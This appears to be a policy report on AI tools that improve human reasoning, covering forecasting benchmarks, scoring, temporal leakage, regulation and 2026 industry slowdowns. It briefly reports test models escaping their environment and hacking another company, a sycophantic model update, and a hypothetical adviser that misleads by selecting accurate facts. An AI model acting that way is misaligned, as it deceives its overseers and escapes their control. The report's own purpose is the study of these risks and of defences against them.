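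It also fails if trust passes from a good tool to a bad one. For example, a charity might teach officials to rely on its excellent AI adviser, then run out of money. The officials might keep relying on AI advice but buy a worse product. And it fails if the careful project means well but its tool is no more accurate than the others.

As a further safeguard, Gooen suggests that developers could use their own tools to predict whether more progress would do harm, and stop if it would. But a subtly biased tool might wrongly predict that developing it further is safe, and a developer with investors to satisfy might ignore a warning, so outsiders with different tools should make the assessment too.

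### What makes a project lower-risk

The table gives rough judgements based on these arguments.

| Tool | Risk of speeding up AI | Risk of misuse | Risk of undeserved lasting trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source tracing and fact-checking | Low | Low | High if one tool becomes the accepted judge of truth |
| Forecasting | Medium | Medium, lower if everyone sees the forecasts | Low for short-range questions, because users can check its record |
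| Advisers for high-stakes decisions | Medium | High if only a few people have them | High |
| Tools for moral and conceptual reasoning | Medium to high | Medium | High |
| General research agents | High | High | Medium |

A lower-risk project uses existing models and improves the data, tests or interface around them. It gives many people the same information and lets them check it against sources or later events. Its users can also take their records to a competitor, which makes a bad choice easier to reverse.

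It also matters who builds the tool. Forethought prefers developers whose income doesn't depend on engagement, profit or political influence, but accepts that few of them will have enough computing power to build the best tools. As a compromise, it suggests that smaller public-spirited organisations test larger organisations' tools and publish the results. Such evaluators add little to AI progress and give users a reason to leave a bad tool.

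Openness requires more care, because published details can help someone copy dangerous work. Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect how a tool works and behaves, so they can settle disputes about whether it deserves trust. Publishing everything is usually sensible for a source tracer. For a new training method or a study of manipulation, a developer could let independent auditors inspect the work without releasing the parts that would help someone copy it. The LessWrong essay recommends that people doing such research invite others to look for dangers in their plans and decide in advance how they will handle risky findings. Deciding early helps because a team that has just made an exciting discovery has strong reasons to publish it.

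## Ways to steer AI development towards better reasoning

A funder who has chosen a tool to support can try to speed up its development or improve it by supplying data and tests, influencing how AI companies use their computing power, helping to create paying customers, or campaigning for laws. The evidence is strongest for data and tests, because researchers can measure a model's performance before and after training. Most of the other approaches are supported only by arguments and a few examples.

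### Writing forecasting questions automatically

Developers need thousands of forecasting questions with known answers, and people produce these slowly. Even with AI help, a person takes about 13 minutes to look up and confirm the answer to one question. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system built at FutureSearch that does nearly all of this work with AI:

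1. **Seeds.** The researchers gave the system 2,500 texts, mostly recent news articles, to tie the questions to real events.
2. **Drafts.** An AI agent read each text, searched the web and proposed up to seven rough questions, which produced 14,073 in all.
3. **Exact wording.** Another agent added precise rules for deciding the answer.
4. **Checks.** Separate agents judged whether each question was worth asking, unambiguous and possible for software to settle. Only questions with top marks on all three went through.
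5. **Duplicates.** The system grouped similar questions and removed repeats, leaving 1,499.
6. **Answers.** After the deadlines had passed, three AI agents looked up each result. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, an agent running on another company's model broke the tie.

A human expert checked 100 of the answers and found four mistakes. With such a small sample, the true error rate could be from about 2 to 10 per cent. The expert also judged three of the 100 questions unusable, whereas Metaculus has had to cancel about 8 per cent of its human-written questions.

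The agents tend to make mistakes when they have to fill in a form to search a database, or confirm that something obscure didn't happen. One question asked whether the US government would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The agents relied on the lack of news reports and got the answer wrong. A forecaster trained on such answers could learn that bureaucratic events that get no news coverage never happen.

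Developers can create forecasting questions without waiting for events to happen by basing them on news that has already been published. Chandak and colleagues started with 248,321 articles. One model wrote three questions for each article, and another discarded or repaired them, leaving 52,183, about 7 per cent. The repairs were essential because more than 40 per cent of the questions selected at an earlier stage contained their own answer, and a model trained on unrepaired questions became worse at forecasting.

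*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes subtler problems with testing forecasters on past events. Newspapers seldom report what didn't happen, so questions written from their articles tend to be about things that did. One earlier dataset asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. A question can also give away its answer by being in the test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on settled questions can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

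A small team can do this, and Coefficient Giving paid for FutureSearch's work. Access to news may become a problem, since Reuters and the Associated Press already block the archive that Chandak and colleagues used. But *AlphaBet* (2026), a later project on training forecasting agents, applied their method to newer articles from a different set of newspapers.

### What the score rewards

The usual score for these questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many questions, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

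Using scores like this as a training reward improves models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of one model trained with different scoring rules. Every version had a better Brier score than the original on 965 questions kept out of training. The choice of reward also affects how a model behaves. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, their model became badly overconfident. When they rewarded only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 per cent of the time. Combining the two rewards cut this to about 4 per cent.

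The average Brier score also gives little credit for foreseeing rare events. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are like coin tosses and half concern events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but only guesses at the coin tosses averages 0.125. One with no insight into the rare events who does fairly well on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, and so ranks higher. Someone worried about catastrophes might well prefer the first forecaster, so a test meant to help with AI risk should report rare events separately.

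### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new method beats its old one. It tries both on 1,000 independent questions and records the difference in Brier score on each. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is

0.2 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.006

A true gain of 0.02 is about three times the standard error, so the team would probably detect it. With only 100 questions, the standard error would be 0.02, as large as the gain, so the team couldn't tell the improvement from luck.

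In an experiment, Bosse and colleagues broke each of 500 questions into smaller ones and researched those too. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. They call this significant in their summary, but the improvement appeared in 94.4 per cent of resampled versions of the data, just short of even a lenient 95 per cent standard. They also did the extra research two days later than the rest, when slightly more news was available. The method looks promising, but a larger test could easily find a smaller effect.

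The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. In FutureSearch's set, 121 of the 1,499 questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could settle many of them. Suppose 1,000 questions come in groups of ten, and the differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is 1 + (9 × 0.3) = 3.7 times as large, and the standard error rises to about 0.012. The 1,000 questions provide only as much information as about 270 independent ones, and the gain of 0.02 is no longer clear.

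Correlated questions also reward gambling. Suppose an evenly balanced election decides every question in a contest. An honest forecaster says 50 per cent each time and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who treats one result as certain scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1, for an average of 0.5. But if twenty gamblers enter and split evenly between the candidates, ten of them get perfect scores and the honest forecaster comes eleventh. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that no single event decides the ranking.

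Developers tend to improve whatever a popular test measures, so good tests are worth funding, but a narrow one is risky. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides environments in which developers can replay past events to train and test forecasting agents. Half of its test forecasts cover six days or less, according to *AlphaBet*. Training on it may produce excellent forecasts of next week's news but do little to help a minister planning five years ahead. FutureSearch's researchers suggest extending their system to conditional questions, which matter more to governments.

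### Models that don't know what happened next

Researchers could test long-range forecasting quickly by asking a model trained only on text from before 2005 to forecast the following ten years. They could score its forecasts the same day and compare different ways of reasoning.

Ordinary models are unreliable for this purpose. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, but when researchers told the model that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible meeting. A model's release date is a safer limit, because its training data can't include anything later, but then the test can only use recent events.

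Even a faint memory of events can distort a test of a model's forecasting. Suppose that, without any memory of an event, a model would give it a 40 per cent chance, and the event then happened. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a half-remembered article moves the forecast halfway to certainty, the forecast rises to 70 per cent and the score improves to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this result and also shows that the usual check for memory, looking for better scores on older questions than on newer ones, doesn't work. Four of five leading models showed that pattern on questions settled after their training ended, whose answers they couldn't have memorised. They did better on the older questions because models have more knowledge of the period close to their cutoff.

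Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump in scores at the cutoff, or comparing the model with one that certainly hasn't seen the answers. Models trained only on older text could serve as that comparison. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a family of chat models with strict cutoff dates, and they treat these models' accuracy as a cautious minimum for how much a model can predict without hindsight.

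Other researchers have used much earlier cutoffs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, announced talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one whose knowledge stops just before the First World War. Keeping out later information took a lot of work, because scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and the examples that teach a model to hold a conversation usually come from modern people or modern AI. Luo and colleagues therefore limited the words in each example answer almost entirely to those in the historical passage it came from. They report that talkie can name the US president in 1936 despite its cutoff.

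These models are also weak. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the 1913 model got 28 per cent right, only slightly better than guessing among four options. A modern model about half the size got 52 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because the questions assume modern knowledge. Still, a way of reasoning that fails with the 1913 model might work well with a far more capable one. A weak model can also mislead researchers who use it for comparison, because it may not benefit as usual from recent knowledge. They would then mistake the stronger model's normal advantage for memory.

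Historical data is limited. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examines whether models that read old central-bank statements are interpreting them or remembering what the economy did next. Even with a series of models with known training cutoffs, a single year had too few varied outcomes to show whether a model remembered individual quarters. Tests of ten-year forecasts would have the same problem because there have been few separate decades to test them on.

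A large AI company could feed a model its training data in date order, as Finnveden suggests in his 2024 essay for Forethought. If the company saved a copy of the model after each year of data, one training run would produce a series of capable models with different cutoffs. But it would have to commit to this before an expensive run began, and nobody knows whether the ordering would make the final model worse. A philanthropist could pay for smaller trials to find out.

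### What AI companies decide

Forethought wants company leaders and governments to set aside computing power for epistemic tools, because it is likely to become scarce as AI does more of the research. A later Forethought article adds that both will need help judging which tools deserve it. A few executives could do more with one decision than a charity could in years. But companies could also use the same computers to train their next commercial model, and outsiders can't easily check whether they keep a promise. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. A year later Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the research team never received it. A pledge for epistemic tools would be more credible if it specified an amount and a period that an auditor could confirm.

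Finnveden also wants teams inside AI companies to build forecasting tools for their own colleagues. People who work beside their users learn what those users need. In 2024 he worried that the models weren't yet good enough to be really helpful, but that is less of a concern for short-range forecasts now. A company can still ignore or disband an internal team, and the team's members may hesitate to forecast that the company's main product will cause an accident.

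Companies can also publish rules on how their models should treat the truth. These rules help outsiders most when they describe how the company actually trains the model. Finnveden points to "constitutional AI", a method in which a short written document guides much of the training. A company can publish this document without releasing all its data, and readers can check it for bias. Readers still have to trust that the company followed it, so he suggests whistleblower protection and outside audits. Companies also need to test whether their models follow the rules. OpenAI added a pre-launch check for sycophancy only after it had released a flattering update to GPT-4o.

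### Independent tests of truthfulness

An outside organisation could regularly test the most popular AI models and publish the results. Finnveden would include the shares of each model's statements that are clearly true, debatable and clearly false, along with results from lie-detection methods, which look for signs that a model is saying something it doesn't believe. The published results should also include how often each model refuses to answer, because a model could avoid every falsehood by declining hard questions.

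Universities and charities could start this testing without the companies' permission, although lie detection may require access to a model's internal workings. Finnveden thinks that even simple public tests could slightly improve companies' incentives, though nobody has measured the effect. Forecasting contests suggest that developers will compete for a good public score, but also show how a company might train for the test and neglect everything outside it. Evaluators can make this harder by changing their questions often and keeping some secret.

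Someone also has to decide which statements are clearly false, and people who distrust the evaluator will distrust its report. Finnveden suggests using several evaluators with different political loyalties. If a conservative institute and a progressive one both find that a model misreports crime figures, the finding is hard to dismiss as partisan. He also imagines rival groups training their own truth-seeking AIs and noticing where the AIs' answers agree. Such agreement would be even more convincing, but few groups could afford to train their own AI.

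Evaluators don't yet know what evidence would change people's minds. An engineer might want to reproduce an experiment, while a busy legislator will probably rely on someone she trusts. Finnveden suggests asking officials, AI researchers and voters from each party what would convince them, though he warns that people are bad at predicting how they would react to hypothetical situations.

### Creating paying customers

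Governments can influence developers through what they buy. A ministry could require any supplier of an AI adviser to publish its record on past forecasts, give the same facts to every department and admit independent testers. Suppliers who wanted the contract would have a reason to comply, and other customers might benefit too. Mantic's sales to the British government don't show whether a buyer's requirements can change how developers build forecasters. Finnveden weakly preferred to improve the tools elsewhere first, because he expected working with governments to be slow. But Todd's plan relies on leaders already using a tool before a crisis, which is a reason not to wait too long.

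Smaller institutions, such as a parliamentary library or a city's transport department, could act sooner by trying an early version, reporting its faults and showing others what it can do. Forethought notes that the obstacle is sometimes a clumsy interface or poor protection for confidential documents, and a team can fix those without improving the AI. But early use can entrench a poor tool, so a trial should have an end date and compare the tool with at least one rival.

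Prizes suit problems that many people could solve. Forethought suggests that a prize for better benchmarks may achieve more than collecting data directly. However, a prize for first place encourages the kind of gambling described earlier. One winner of a human forecasting contest in 2022 said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning, not to make each answer as accurate as possible. Organisers could instead split the money among everyone who beats a set standard over several rounds.

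A purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet if it meets agreed conditions. Donors have used such commitments for vaccines. They could help with tools that each government needs only once, such as the $10 million adviser on AI treaties imagined earlier. If twenty governments each promised $500,000 for a tool that passed certain tests, a developer would know in advance that it could recover its costs. The tests are fairly easy to write for forecasts but difficult for less measurable products. A commitment to buy "good strategic advice" would either attract no developers or end in a dispute over whether the product qualified.

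### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

The United States already uses government purchasing to influence what AI tells people. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. One is truth-seeking, which includes answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. The other is ideological neutrality, which means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance that December, and agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

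Many supporters of epistemic AI would welcome both principles on paper. The order also lets suppliers show they are open about a model's judgements by disclosing its instructions or test results, which could help outside evaluators. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological bias, and officials who answer to the president decide how agencies apply the order. A later president could use the same power against different views. Because companies sell much the same model to everyone, a rule for government contracts could also affect the answers the public gets.

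Finnveden had suggested a similar requirement in early 2024, but with a non-partisan body verifying that AI used in government is neutral and honest. Such a body would take longer to set up and could still be captured by one side, but it would at least separate the test from the buyer's politics.

### Laws on what AI may tell people

Finnveden proposes two laws that would restrict manipulation without making the government decide what is true. One would stop anyone from paying an AI company to make its chatbot more favourable to them. For example, a drug company couldn't pay for a popular assistant to praise its painkiller. Investigators could look for contracts and payments without having to know how good the painkiller is. The law wouldn't stop an AI company from making its assistant favour the company's own products, since nobody is paying it to do so.

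The other law would forbid an AI from systematically making directly contradictory claims to different audiences. A campaign's chatbot couldn't tell tenants that its candidate will keep rent control and tell landlords that he will abolish it. A regulator could pose as both and compare the answers. The rule would need exceptions for fiction, debating practice, and a model that has learned something new. A careful campaign could get around it by telling each group only the facts that the group wants to hear.

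Finnveden is much more wary of laws against false statements. He thinks a ban on blatant falsehoods could be good if judges applied it reasonably and set a high threshold, but very bad if it were used to push political agendas. Even honest officials could do damage, since a regulator that followed the World Health Organization's advice in early 2020 might have punished an AI for correctly saying that COVID-19 was airborne.

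Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban's conditions protect ordinary advertising and honest argument, but they make it narrow. It could plausibly cover a chatbot that talks a lonely user into giving away her savings, but probably not one that uses selective facts to slightly shift the views of a million voters, because a regulator would struggle to prove that the chatbot had impaired anyone's decision or caused significant harm.

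Legislators could test a proposed AI rule before adopting it. Finnveden suggests experiments in which an AI tries to persuade people of falsehoods with and without the rule, while another group uses the restricted AI for honest purposes. For example, if requiring a source for every claim barely reduced false beliefs but made the AI much less useful, legislators could drop the rule.

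## Epistemic AI compared with technical alignment and AI governance

A safe, useful project can still be a poor choice if its staff could reduce risk more elsewhere. Forethought and 80,000 Hours both favour work on epistemic AI, but their staffing advice sounds very different. Forethought wants about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk to move into helpful AI applications now, and thinks more than half could easily be the right share once these applications become important. 80,000 Hours wants perhaps a few hundred more people to work on AI decision-making tools.

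### What the staffing numbers mean

The two recommendations are closer than they sound. By the count mentioned earlier, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, and 30 per cent of that is 330. Thirty per cent of the whole existential-risk field would be more, because the field also includes people who work on pandemics and nuclear war.

The recommendations also cover different work. Forethought's 30 per cent covers epistemic tools, coordination tools and tools for specific dangers. It would include an alignment researcher who records her experiments so that an AI can learn to run them, even if she never builds anything that helps officials think. If the 330 people were divided evenly between the three groups, about 110 would work on epistemic tools and 110 on coordination tools. 80,000 Hours wants a few hundred people for the first two groups alone, so it may want as many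 people building epistemic tools as Forethought does.

Forethought and 80,000 Hours disagree more about how far the field should grow. Forethought expects AI systems to eventually do a clear majority of important work, so it thinks people can achieve more by directing that labour than by adding their own. 80,000 Hours would rather have a small group find out what works, and invite more people later if the field proves promising.

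Forethought thinks many people can build epistemic AI tools at the same time. 80,000 Hours points out that there are few jobs in the field, so newcomers may have to start their own projects, and it recommends the work to entrepreneurial people with good judgement about priorities. It expects some projects to achieve very little and some to do harm, but acknowledges that Forethought is more optimistic and that its own view may underrate the field.

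Both recommendations date from 2025, before several start-ups were selling forecasts about as good as those of the best human forecasters. That weakens the case for sending many more people into short-range forecasting, but does little to weaken the case for working on tools that companies still neglect.

### Five points of comparison

| | Epistemic AI | Technical alignment | AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
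| Problem addressed | Mistaken decisions about many dangers | AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended | Races, misuse and unsafe development |
| Crowding | Few safety-motivated projects, but many companies in forecasting | About 600 people in 2025, and AI companies are moving staff into safety | Part of a non-technical field of about 500 people in 2025 |
| Feedback on success | Fast for short-range forecasts, poor for advice on rare decisions | Fast for tests on current models, poor for more capable ones | Clear when a law passes, slow on whether it reduces risk |
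| Who must agree | Nobody to build a tool, but its users to adopt it | The companies that train leading models | Legislators, and often rival companies or countries |
| How it fails | Nobody uses the tool, or people trust a misleading one | A method works in tests and fails on a stronger system | A weak rule gives false comfort, or rivals ignore a strong one |

Forethought argues that epistemic and other risk-reducing applications compare well with both technical alignment and AI governance. It thinks they often offer more leverage than direct technical work, because they help steer much larger amounts of AI labour and fewer people have explored them. It also thinks that political work offers few important opportunities for influence, so people have to compete for them, whereas toolmakers can work in parallel without getting in one another's way.

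The argument about parallel work is convincing for building the tools but not for getting people to use them. Fifty teams could each build an adviser for ministers, but a ministry will probably adopt only one or two, so the teams would end up competing too. Vaintrob returned to the problem of adoption several times in a podcast about the proposal. She suggested, among other remedies, improving the platforms people already use, for instance with a benchmark that measures how much better informed people are after using an AI tool. This wouldn't require winning new users, but the platforms' owners would have to care about the score.

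An older profile, 80,000 Hours' *Improving decision making in key institutions*, suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to AI. It covers forecasting, prediction markets and reforms to how governments work. 80,000 Hours guesses that 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the most promising approaches. The people it consulted disagreed a lot about what to do, which left it less confident in this area than in better-defined problems such as AI safety. It also had little evidence on how much decisions inside large institutions improve with better forecasting methods.

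Another objection in the profile is that people who already know which problem is most pressing might do better to work on it directly. Someone convinced that misaligned AI is the main danger could study alignment without first trying to help officials notice the danger. Epistemic work has the advantage if misjudgement is preventing a solution, or if people don't know which danger will be the worst.

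Technical alignment has also become more crowded since 2025. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Not all of them will do alignment research, but the transfer is large relative to a field of about 600, so an additional outside alignment researcher is somewhat less valuable unless she works on something the companies neglect.

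### How the three depend on one another

The trustworthiness of an epistemic tool depends on the model inside it. If a company's directors ask an AI adviser whether the model planned to replace it is safe, a misaligned adviser could understate the danger while citing only accurate facts. Alignment matters a great deal for an adviser that plans and selects evidence on its own, and less for a source-tracing tool, because people can follow each link themselves.

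Scalable oversight helps with both problems. Researchers can use it to review an AI's safety experiments, and a minister's staff can use it to review a briefing on an export ban. Vaintrob suggested training specialised AI graders for fields with little ground truth, and saw a connection with scalable oversight. The overlap makes this research worthwhile, but a flaw in the method could mislead both the researchers and the minister's staff in the same way.

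Governance needs officials who understand what they are regulating and can, for example, assess companies' risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. An official with a good epistemic tool could trace each claim in a report to its evidence and notice when there was none. But no tool can trace a claim to evidence that a company has withheld, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The official would need a law giving her access to that evidence before the tool could help.

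Alignment researchers in turn need leaders who will listen. The researchers might show that a model deceives its testers, and the leaders might release the model anyway because they think the result is a curiosity.

The dependencies affect where one more person is useful. In a made-up case, suppose that an AI adviser's warning is sound with probability 0.9, that officials believe a sound warning with probability 0.1, and that they have the power to act on it with probability 0.5. The chance that all three hold is

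0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045

or 4.5 per cent. Adding 0.1 to the probability that the warning is sound raises this to 5 per cent, and adding 0.1 to the probability that officials have the power to act raises it to 5.4 per cent. Adding 0.1 to the probability that they believe the warning raises it to 9 per cent. With different starting figures, the best investment would be alignment or governance. Someone choosing between the three therefore needs a view on which is now the weakest, as well as on which matters most.

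### A sensitivity example

Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 10 per cent, and that it would halve if everyone who mattered had perfectly calibrated beliefs. The halving is slightly more cautious than Finnveden's guess. Suppose also that a large programme of epistemic work moves people 1 per cent of the way to perfect calibration. If the benefit is proportional to the movement, the programme reduces the risk by

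10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 percentage points

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Reduction in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Takeover risk is 2 per cent | 0.01 |
| Takeover risk is 30 per cent | 0.15 |
| Perfect calibration removes only a tenth of the risk | 0.01 |
| Programme goes 0.1 per cent of the way | 0.005 |
| Programme goes 5 per cent of the way | 0.25 |

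Getting even 1 per cent of the way is ambitious. In the earlier estimate, a single charity had about a 1 per cent chance of informing one decision, and that would be a much smaller achievement than moving everyone's beliefs on every important decision.

The benefit may also not be proportional to how far beliefs move towards what the evidence supports. Suppose a company's directors will delay a model if they put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. They believe it is 1 per cent, and the evidence supports 20 per cent. Moving them 1 per cent of the way raises their estimate to 1.19 per cent, and they release the model as planned. Moving them halfway raises it to 10.5 per cent, and they delay. Their decision changes only when their estimate reaches 10 per cent, which is about 47 per cent of the way.

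Other directors may already be at 9.9 per cent, so a slight push would change their decision. If the people who matter start at many different distances from their thresholds, the average effect of a small push could be roughly proportional to its size. The calculation also works if "1 per cent of the way" means a 1 per cent chance of complete success and otherwise no effect. A funder should ask which of these applies to a project, because spreading slightly better information widely is different from preparing for one crucial decision.

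Proportionality holds least well in races. If two rivals will slow down only when both understand the danger, and a programme has an independent 1 per cent chance of persuading each, the chance of persuading both is 1 in 10,000. The reduction in risk falls from 0.05 percentage points to 0.0005. If both rivals trust the same source, they may be persuaded together or not at all, and the chance could stay close to 1 per cent. This is a good reason to favour forecasts shared by rivals over private advice to one of them.

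To match the original 0.05 points, a rival programme has to remove one two-hundredth of the takeover risk. For example, an alignment technique might remove a fifth of the risk if it worked and every leading company used it. An alignment programme would then have to add 2.5 percentage points to the chance of both happening. If a law would remove a quarter of the risk, a governance programme would have to add 2 percentage points to the chance that it passes and companies obey it. The starting risk of 10 per cent doesn't affect these comparisons, since all three programmes reduce the same risk, but it does matter when a funder compares AI with pandemics.

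The comparison also assumes that the two programmes need similar resources. If the alignment programme needs a fifth as many equally skilled people, it only has to raise the technique's chances by half a percentage point to do as well per person. Side effects can also reverse the result. In the earlier example, each lost month of preparation added 0.5 percentage points of risk. At that rate, bringing advanced AI forward by three days would cancel the epistemic programme's whole benefit.

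None of these figures is a measurement. They suggest that an epistemic programme that sounds modest would be fairly hard for its rivals to match if it really achieved 1 per cent, but that 1 per cent is the figure most open to doubt.

### The 2025 case for speeding up

Slowing dangerous AI is the part of governance that competes most directly with building tools, since either can ensure that protections are in place before the danger arrives. In 2025 Forethought considered slowing down less promising and less neglected than building tools, mainly because a team can build a tool without anyone's permission, while a delay needs wide agreement. Market pressure also makes delay harder, because when campaigners discourage some investors or developers from pursuing a profitable technology, others may take their place.

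80,000 Hours largely agreed, adding that a new tool doesn't threaten any powerful company's profits. This is true of a fact-checker, but a trusted AI adviser may threaten a company's profits if it advises governments to stop that company from training its next model.

Both organisations saw the approaches as compatible. 80,000 Hours also mentioned regulation that would let companies take their time over safety without the disadvantage of slowing down alone. In 2025 such regulation was mostly a proposal from outside the industry, but in 2026 the companies' staff and leaders took it up.

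### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of AI development for everyone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. More than 1,200 people eventually signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

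The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz thought this distinction helped people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders expected to need a way to slow down, but weaker evidence that they wanted to slow down yet.

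OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Extra time improves safety only if people use it to build defences, so his argument for slowing down also supports work on protective tools.

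On 12 September Amodei went further and urged companies to improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) named competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated effort.

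Agreement did not immediately slow development everywhere. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, but Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, and METR concluded that its rate of improvement had roughly doubled. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Amodei made his appeal during METR's assessment.

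On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay, postponing the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

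Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a full stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the overall pace.

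A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they suggest setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its model. They say the September pause had "a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

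### What the slowdowns change

Forethought's claim that delay needs consensus now looks too strong when applied to a single company, because OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their work without waiting for a treaty. The claim still holds for the industry as a whole. Amodei himself says that only a law can ensure wide compliance, and the delays so far have been short, partial and easy for the companies to end.

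A company that delays alone can postpone a dangerous ability by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose Anthropic would have developed the ability in month 12 and its nearest rival in month 13. If only Anthropic waits six weeks, or about 1.4 months, the rival develops it in month 13. If every leading company waits six weeks, the ability arrives in about month 13.4. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a joint delay can postpone the ability much longer than a solo one.

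Delaying dangerous capabilities and speeding up defensive tools can also reinforce each other. In the earlier example of mass deception, the danger arrived in month 12 and the defensive tool in month 14. If the companies jointly delayed by six weeks, the unprotected period would shrink from two months to about 0.6 months. A project that brought the tool forward by three weeks would then close the gap, though neither step would be enough alone. This assumes that the tool runs on existing models, since a delay that also held up the tool would not shorten the unprotected period. If the companies waited a full year, the tool would arrive first without the project's help.

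Better tools might make a longer slowdown possible. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included all relevant parties. If Amodei mainly objects that rivals would continue, trustworthy verification could remove that objection, and shared forecasts might help the parties agree on when to stop. If he would oppose even a universal pause, because he values the benefits of AI or thinks Anthropic can build it safely, verification won't change his mind, but evidence about the risk might.

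The events of 2026 therefore weaken Forethought's view that slowing down is unpromising, but strengthen its view that slowing down isn't neglected. When the heads of AI companies are already calling for restraint, another general appeal adds little, and detailed work on thresholds, evaluators' access and enforcement probably adds more. For example, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

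### Who should choose which

Epistemic AI is the strongest choice for someone who can build a product, tolerates uncertainty and already has a likely user. A former official who knows how a ministry prepares its decisions could work with an engineer to achieve something that neither an AI company nor a research institute is likely to attempt. An engineer with no user in mind has less reason to choose epistemic AI, especially short-range forecasting.

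A talented machine-learning researcher will usually do more good in technical alignment than in epistemic AI, because her skills are scarce and AI advisers can't be trusted without alignment. If she is torn between the two, scalable oversight is a particularly attractive option. She should be more cautious about working on general reasoning methods, which could speed up AI development as well as improve AI advice.

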